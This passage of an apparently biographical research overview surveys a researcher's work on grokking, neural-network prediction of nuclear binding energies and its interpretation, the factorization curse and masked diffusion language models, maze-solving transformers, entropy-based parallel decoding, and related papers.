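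*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) probably gives the account closest to the 2022 paper. Chou and colleagues tracked the last layer separately from the rest of the network on three kinds of task. The internal representation improved gradually from early in training, while the last layer adapted to the training examples faster. This resembles the competition between embeddings and decoder, although Chou and colleagues divide the network at a different place. They also found that one case of grokking on handwritten digits, reported in another 2022 paper by Liu, Michaud and Tegmark without Nolte, came from unusual training settings and disappeared under standard ones.

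There is still no agreed explanation, and a single one may not exist. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) points out that similar learning curves can have different causes.

### Predicting the properties of nuclei

The circle in the transformer's embeddings reflected a fact about modular addition. Nolte and his colleagues at MIT next looked for such structure in nuclear physics, which physicists only partly understand. A nucleus consists of $Z$ protons and $N$ neutrons, and its binding energy is the energy needed to separate them completely. Physicists can calculate this energy from the underlying theory only for the smallest nuclei, but they need it for many others, including unstable ones that matter for how heavy elements form.

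In *NuCLR* (2023), Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues trained one network to predict binding energy, charge radius (the size of the nucleus as measured by its electric charge), the energy needed to remove a proton or neutron, and the energy available for four kinds of decay. Kitouni and Nolte contributed equally to the paper. The network takes three embeddings of 1,024 numbers each: one for $Z$, one for $N$ and one for the property to predict. Because all the properties share the same embeddings for $Z$ and $N$, data on one property can improve predictions of another.

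The table gives typical (root-mean-square) errors. For scale, the binding energy of a nucleus with 100 particles is several hundred thousand kiloelectronvolts (keV). A femtometre (fm) is a millionth of a nanometre.

| | Binding energy (keV) | Charge radius (fm) |
|---|---|---|
| WS4, the most accurate physics model | about 300 | about 0.02 |
| Best earlier machine-learning model, with WS4's predictions as input | about 140 | – |
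| NuCLR | 130 | 0.011 |
| Needed for nuclear physics and astrophysics | below 100 | below 0.01 |

NuCLR predicted binding energy only slightly better than the earlier machine-learning model, but it did not need WS4. Its error was 79 keV for nuclei with more than 28 protons and 28 neutrons.

Such tests are easy to get wrong because nuclear data overlap. The binding energy $B$ of a nucleus is that of its neighbour with one neutron fewer plus the energy $S_n$ needed to remove the extra neutron:

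$$B(Z,N) = B(Z,N-1) + S_n(Z,N)$$

A network trained on both numbers on the right can calculate the answer instead of predicting it. Kitouni and colleagues therefore trained 100 versions, withheld a different 1% of the nuclei from each, and removed the neighbouring values that could be used to calculate the answers.

### What the embeddings contained

Like the toy model for addition, the network received its inputs, here proton and neutron numbers, as arbitrary symbols. Early in training, its neutron embeddings nevertheless separated into even and odd numbers. This matches a known effect in which neutrons pair up, so nuclei with an even number of them are more strongly bound. The even numbers also formed chains that broke at the "magic numbers", such as 28, 50 and 82. In the shell model, the standard picture of nuclear structure, a shell of energy levels is full at each of these numbers.

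It helped that the network predicted only how far each binding energy deviates from an old formula, and that the training data included estimates for nuclei that nobody has measured. Without the formula, the accuracy and the final embeddings were similar, but the shell structure was less clear early in training. Later in training the chains became spirals, which the 2023 paper did not explain.

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, took up the spirals. Nolte was by then at Meta, and he and Kitouni again contributed equally. The paper belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a network's internal numbers how it computes its answers. The main point of comparison was the formula just mentioned, which treats the nucleus as a drop of liquid. With $A = Z + N$, it is

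$$E_B = a_V A - a_S A^{2/3} - a_C\frac{Z^2-Z}{A^{1/3}} - a_A\frac{(N-Z)^2}{A} + \delta(N,Z)$$

The first term (volume) grows with the number of particles. The next two correct for particles at the surface, which have fewer neighbours, and for the repulsion between protons. The fourth (asymmetry) lowers the energy when the numbers of protons and neutrons differ, and the last (pairing) favours even numbers.

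The embeddings formed a helix in the three directions in which they varied most. Stretching the helix shifted the predictions in the same way as changing the volume term would. Widening it made the binding energy fall off more sharply away from the most stable nuclei, which probably corresponds to the asymmetry term. The helix appeared only when the network had to predict binding energy, and a similar one appeared when the network trained on values from a physicists' formula. Networks whose embeddings were in numerical order, with even and odd numbers well separated, did better on unseen nuclei.

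Principal component analysis, the method that picks out the main directions, can produce wave patterns from data that contain none, so the patterns may be artifacts of the method. Kitouni and colleagues answer that a few of these directions were enough to recover most of the network's accuracy, which would be surprising if the patterns were meaningless.

They then compared the values in the network's second-to-last layer with known physical terms. One component closely resembled the volume term, another the pairing term, and a third the staircase pattern that the shell model predicts around the magic numbers. This comparison could only identify terms that were already known. An automated search for a formula based on the same values produced one that was more accurate than the liquid-drop formula but harder to interpret.

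### Did the network teach physicists anything new?

The 2024 paper presents its results as the rediscovery of known physics and leaves new corrections to future work. In a follow-up without Nolte, *The DNA of nuclear models* (2025), Richardson, Trifinopoulos and Williams trained a simpler version of the network on binding energy alone and explained the helix. Its length encodes the number of particles, which the volume term depends on. The asymmetry term depends only on the difference between $N$ and $Z$, so the network can reuse one circular pattern along the whole helix.

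Richardson and colleagues also traced most of the network's advantage over simple formulas to one regularity. The remaining corrections are approximately a sum of two parts, one that depends only on the number of protons and one that depends only on the number of neutrons:

$$E_{\text{correction}} \approx F_Z(Z) + F_N(N)$$

Robert Jaffe, then an undergraduate at Princeton, and his co-authors had noticed this in 1969, but physicists had apparently forgotten it. Richardson and colleagues applied the rule locally to WS4, using measured values from nearby nuclei, and the error fell from 280 keV to below 120 keV. This simple correction did slightly better than NuCLR, the network that had led to it, which had an error of 130 keV on the same nuclei.

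Through the network, physicists returned to an old idea and found a better use for it. This is a real gain in knowledge, though not a new law, and it took people to recognise what the network had learned. The accuracy figures come from nuclei that physicists have already measured, and the rule is less reliable near nuclei whose proton and neutron numbers are both magic, such as lead-208.

Giacalone, Trifinopoulos and Williams (2026) later used NuCLR in *Learning Nuclear Structure with AI* to predict charge radii and a measure of how far nuclei depart from a spherical shape. Training on several properties at once reduced the radius error from 0.076 to 0.0147 fm. But the network missed a sudden change of shape in zirconium and a zigzag in the radii of mercury nuclei, and its error estimates for mercury were too small to reveal the problem.

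### Public statements on AI

The 2022 paper ends with the hope that theories of this kind could make models more transparent and predictable, which its six authors call "crucial to the task of ensuring the safety of advanced AI systems". The nuclear papers argue that scientists can learn from a network by studying its internal representations, though the 2024 paper adds that some problems may have no interpretable solution. Nolte appears to have given no talks or interviews and written no posts of his own on AI risk, alignment or governance.

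## What has he worked on at Meta?

Nolte joined FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, after leaving MIT in 2023. The 2024 programme of a German physics meeting (DPG-Verhandlungen, *T 94*) lists FAIR as his affiliation for a talk he co-authored on the topological trigger. His exact starting date and job title do not seem to be public.

He has apparently left since. *Collaborators*, an undated web page of a research group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes him as a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, working on fine-tuning (the further training of an existing model). It seems to be the only public source for the move. His last two known papers appeared in May 2025, and dblp listed nothing newer as of September 2025. Versions of the papers dated August 2025 still give FAIR as his affiliation, so he probably left after that.

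At Meta he mostly studied how much it matters in which order a language model predicts the parts of a text.

### Two ways to split a probability

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In next-token prediction, the standard way to train them, the model receives the beginning of a text and gives a probability for every possible next token. Training then raises the probability of the token that really came next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

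$$p(x_1, x_2, x_3, \dots) = p(x_1)\,p(x_2|x_1)\,p(x_3|x_1,x_2)\cdots$$

The bar means "given". Going from left to right is only one possible factorization. With two tokens $a$ and $b$ there are two:

$$p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b|a) = p(b)\,p(a|b)$$

Suppose $a$ is one of 1,000 equally likely people and $b$ is that person's date of birth, which nobody else on the list shares. Each correct pair has the same probability whether we start from the name or the date, because the first item has probability 1/1,000 and the second then has probability 1. Three tokens can be ordered in six ways, and ten in more than 3.6 million.

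True probabilities always obey this equation, but a trained network need not. If every training text gives the name first, training adjusts only $p(a)$ and $p(b|a)$. These do determine the reverse probability:

$$p(a|b) = \frac{p(a)\,p(b|a)}{\sum_{a'} p(a')\,p(b|a')}$$

However, the model would have to try every name on the list to calculate it. It instead produces an output that training never corrected when it is given the date and asked to continue with a name. Lukas Berglund and colleagues named this failure the reversal curse in 2023.

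In *The Factorization Curse* (2024), Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues treat the reversal curse as one case of a more general problem, in which a model can perform perfectly in the order it was trained on but poorly in any other. For example, a model that has memorised a table of footballers, with each name before its statistics, may invent players when a user asks who fits certain statistics.

### Training on every order

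Training on reversed text as well fails as a remedy when a name has several tokens. Reversing "Ada Lovelace … 1815" gives "1815 … Lovelace Ada", so the model learns to produce "Lovelace" first, but an answer in normal order has to begin with "Ada". The reversal would have to keep names intact, which requires finding all the names first.

Masked training, an older method, hides a fixed share of the tokens, often 15%, and has the model predict them from the text on both sides. If a name is long, some of it usually stays visible, which makes the rest easier to guess. A model that has only filled small gaps is also bad at writing whole answers.

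Kitouni and colleagues changed one thing about masked training. They drew the hidden share at random, anywhere from nothing to everything. For two tokens, this makes training maximise

$$\tfrac12\big[\log p(a)+\log p(b|a)\big]+\tfrac12\big[\log p(b)+\log p(a|b)\big]$$

which is the average over both orders. The same four terms can also be grouped by how much is hidden: $\log p(a)$ and $\log p(b)$ are the predictions with both tokens hidden, and the other two are the predictions with one hidden. Hiding random amounts therefore amounts to training on every order at once. The result is a masked diffusion model. The objective came from a 2023 paper that Kitouni and Nolte wrote with James Hensman and Bhaskar Mitra.

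The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Forward" questions follow the order of the training text and "backward" questions reverse it.

| Test | Next-token | Next-token, plus reversed text | Fixed masking | Random masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented pairs, forward | 100 | 100 | 21 | 100 |
| Invented pairs, backward | 0 | 0 | 22 | 100 |
| Fictional biographies, forward | 100 | 100 | 8 | 100 |
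| Fictional biographies, backward | 0 | 0 | 8 | 68 |
| Wikipedia facts, forward | 14 | – | 3.4 | 11 |
| Wikipedia facts, backward | 4.3 | – | 2.7 | 7.9 |
| Finding a path | 50 | 49 | – | 100 |

A model could pass the first test by assuming that every relation works both ways, which is wrong for a sentence like "Alice likes Bob". Kitouni and colleagues checked for this with chains of three items, in which the middle item has a different item before and after it. A model trained with random masking answered every question correctly in both directions. A model trained to predict the next token on text with whole names reversed confused the two directions in 44% of cases, but not when a marker set off the reversed names.

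The Wikipedia test is the most realistic, and random masking had its weakest results there. It did better than the other methods on backward questions but still got over 90% of them wrong, and it did worse than next-token training on forward questions. When the training questions could include the reversed version of a test question, its scores rose to 66% forward and 46% backward, compared with 28% and 6.2% for next-token training. Random masking was thus much better at reusing a fact from a question than at extracting one from a passage.

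Kitouni and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a model about 70 times as large as the others. Its accuracy was 21% on forward questions and 5.2% on backward ones. They conclude that the problem "cannot be solved with scale", but one larger model is limited evidence for that.

With random masking, the model may have to predict a distant word from a few scattered ones, which is much harder than predicting the next word. On the biographies, backward accuracy was still rising after 20,000 training steps, long after forward accuracy had levelled off.

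### Finding a way through a maze

The path test in the table comes from Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan. In it, several paths lead out from one starting point, and the model must write down the one that ends at a given goal. Only the first step is difficult, because after that each point has a single successor. During next-token training, the model always receives the correct path so far, so it can get nearly every step right by looking up the successor. It never learns to choose the first step, so it guesses.

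*Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues, 2024) took this further. Nolte is first author, and he and Kitouni contributed equally. The team trained small transformers on 100,000 mazes written out as text, each followed by its solution, and tested them on 2,000 new ones. An answer counted as correct only if the whole path matched the solution.

Nolte and colleagues used two kinds of maze. One has exactly one route that does not double back, while the other has randomly placed walls and often several routes. For the second kind, they took the next-token results from earlier work by Lucas Lehnert and colleagues, who had also trained a model on written records of how a standard search algorithm explores the maze.

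| Maze | Training | Parameters | 10×10 | 20×20 | 30×30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single route | next-token | 8 million | 45.2% | 20.6% | 18.8% |
| Single route | random masking | 8 million | 100% | 100% | 93.8% |
| Scattered walls | next-token | 15 million | 93.6% | 39.0% | 13.3% |
| Scattered walls | next-token | 175 million | 94.9% | 53.5% | 19.3% |
| Scattered walls | next-token, with search records | 175 million | 98.5% | 90.4% | 70.2% |
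| Scattered walls | random masking | 8 million | 98.5% | 95.2% | 85.5% |

All the models in the single-route test wrote their answers from left to right, so the difference came from training, not the order of writing. The next-token model fitted its training mazes faster but did not generalise. Nolte and colleagues suggest this is because it has to make the same predictions each time a maze is repeated, whereas random masking changes which parts the model must predict.

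Larger models also did better. On 20×20 single-route mazes, going from 3 to 8 million parameters raised accuracy with random masking from 85% to 100%. With next-token training, going from 3 to 25 million parameters improved accuracy by 43% in relative terms, but it remained far lower.

The fairest comparison of training efficiency is on the 5×5 maze, which both methods solved. Random masking needed a quarter of the training mazes and 2.17 times fewer passes through the data, but each pass took longer. On eight graphics processors, 2,000 passes took 17.7 hours, compared with 13.7 for next-token training. The paper says that each pass took 7% longer and that random masking was 2.03 times faster overall, but the hours it reports imply 29% longer and about 1.7 times faster.

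The precision of the model's position codes mattered almost as much as the training method. Transformers use these numerical codes to mark where each token is, and storing them with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the score on 30×30 single-route mazes from 40% to 93.8%. With 16-bit codes, the model found roughly the right path but skipped or repeated squares.

These small networks only solve mazes, which ordinary search programs can already do. The results are good evidence that next-token training can prevent a network from learning to look ahead. The paper leaves for future work the question of whether random masking would help a general language model plan.

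### How many positions to fill at once

A masked diffusion model starts an answer with every position hidden and fills the positions in over several steps. It can fill them in any order, but the order affects the quality of the answer. Two such models from 2025, LLaDA (8 billion parameters) and Dream (7 billion), do much better when they first fill the positions where their predictions are most certain than when they fill positions in random order.

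Filling one position at a time is slow, because each step runs the network over the whole sequence and can't reuse earlier calculations as a next-token model does. The usual shortcut is to fill a fixed number of positions per step. This lowers quality because the model chooses each token separately. If "San Diego" and "New York" both fit, it may write "San York".

Ben-Hamu, Gat and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Entropy Bounded Unmasking*, let the number vary. Nolte is the fourth of five authors, all at FAIR. Their rule uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the model is sure of a token:

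$$H = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$$

At each step, the program ranks the hidden positions, for example from most to least certain. It then fills as many from the top of the list as it can while

$$\sum_{l\in U} H_l - \max_{l\in U} H_l \le \gamma$$

where $U$ is the set of positions to fill and $\gamma$ is a limit that the user chooses.

In the example of the two cities, each position has two equally likely tokens and an entropy of 0.69, so the sum minus the maximum is also 0.69. With a limit of 0.1, the program fills only one position, which makes the second certain. If three positions have entropies of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.5, the sum minus the maximum is 0.03, and the program fills all three at once. The rule leaves out the largest entropy because one uncertain token does no harm when the others are practically fixed.

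When computed from the true probabilities, the left side of the rule is a proven upper limit on the error from choosing tokens separately. The program has only the model's probabilities, so the limit is approximate, and it gives no protection when the model is confidently wrong. The method works with existing models without new training.

The table shows how Dream performed on a set of short programming problems. Its answers were about 50 tokens long, and it had 512 positions to fill.

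| Method | Correct | Network runs to fill all 512 positions | Network runs until the answer is complete | Correct, working in blocks of 64 | Network runs, working in blocks of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One position at a time | 58.8% | 512 | 101.7 | 58.8% | 64.6 |
| Entropy rule, $\gamma$ = 0.001 | 59.2% | 174.6 | 49.4 | 59.0% | 38.9 |
| Entropy rule, $\gamma$ = 0.1 | 58.0% | 85.3 | 25.5 | 58.6% | 21.2 |

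In the first count, the rule looks six times faster, but much of that gain comes from positions after the end of the answer, which nobody needs. Stopping at the end of the answer reduces the gain to a factor of four. Even then, the model wastes runs on text beyond the answer, such as a repetition of the instructions. Working in blocks mostly prevents this and leaves a factor of three. Ben-Hamu and colleagues therefore cautiously claim a speed-up of two to three times, measured in network runs rather than seconds.

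Using the rule, a small model also solved Sudokus almost as well in 10 to 15 runs as it did when filling in one position at a time.

Similarly, a model that ranks five films by filling several places at once may put the same film in two of them. In *Learning Distributions over Permutations and Rankings with Factorized Representations* (2025), Severo, Karrer and Nolte avoid this by representing the order differently. In one version, each item is replaced by the number of smaller items to its right, so the order 3, 5, 4, 1, 2 becomes 2, 3, 2, 0, 0. The first number can be anything from 0 to 4, the second anything from 0 to 3, and so on. Every combination within these ranges represents a valid order.

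With this and two related notations, the models always produced valid orders, even when they filled every place in a single run. They also beat earlier methods at reassembling cut-up images. The computing resources needed grow with the square of the number of items, which rules out very long lists.

### Diffusion language models in 2026

According to *Learning Unmasking Policies for Diffusion Language Models*, by Jazbec, Olausson and colleagues, diffusion models have since caught up with next-token models on many tasks. Jazbec and colleagues consider the choice of which positions to fill critical to the design, and they train a program to make that choice. Ben-Hamu and colleagues had proposed this as a next step, so their fixed rule may turn out to be a stage on the way to learned ones.

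Hiding tokens, or masking, is less certain to remain the preferred form of diffusion. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes masking as dominant among methods that work directly on tokens, but finds two alternatives competitive and, on some tasks, better. *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026) reports a comeback of another approach, which represents text as continuous numbers and gradually removes noise from them. These alternatives also give up the strict left-to-right order, so the basic idea behind the 2024 papers does not depend on masking.

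### Memory, encryption and particle collisions

Nolte also worked on how models use earlier text. He is second author of *Memory Mosaics* (2024), led by Jianyu Zhang, which builds networks from associative memories. Kitouni and colleagues cite it for the idea that training on sequences of different lengths helps a network separate a problem into reusable parts. *MagicPIG* (2024), by Zhuoming Chen and ten others including Nolte, reduces the computation needed for attention, the step in which a transformer compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Keeping only the best matches lowered accuracy significantly, whereas sampling from the earlier tokens largely preserved it, even in models with about 70 billion parameters.

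Nolte worked with a group that included François Charton and Kristin Lauter on learning with errors, a mathematical problem behind much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The task is to recover a secret list of numbers from many random sums of them, each slightly wrong. *The cool and the cruel* (2024), on which he is first author, covers an easier case in which the secret consists of zeros and a few ones. After the data is prepared in a standard way, only some positions in the secret remain hard to recover, and the rest can be worked out statistically. The method does not threaten ML-KEM, the main US standard for this type of encryption, which uses a different kind of secret.

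Physics remained a side interest. Besides the second paper on atomic nuclei, he co-wrote *Transforming the Bootstrap* (2024), which is about scattering amplitudes, the formulas physicists use to calculate how likely each outcome of a particle collision is. In a simplified relative of the theory of quarks, physicists can construct these formulas to high precision, but each further level of precision has about four times as many unknown coefficients. Nolte and his co-authors trained transformers to predict unknown coefficients from patterns in the known ones. The approach is still in use. *Learning Scattering Amplitudes with Transformer Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the paper and trains transformers by trial and reward.
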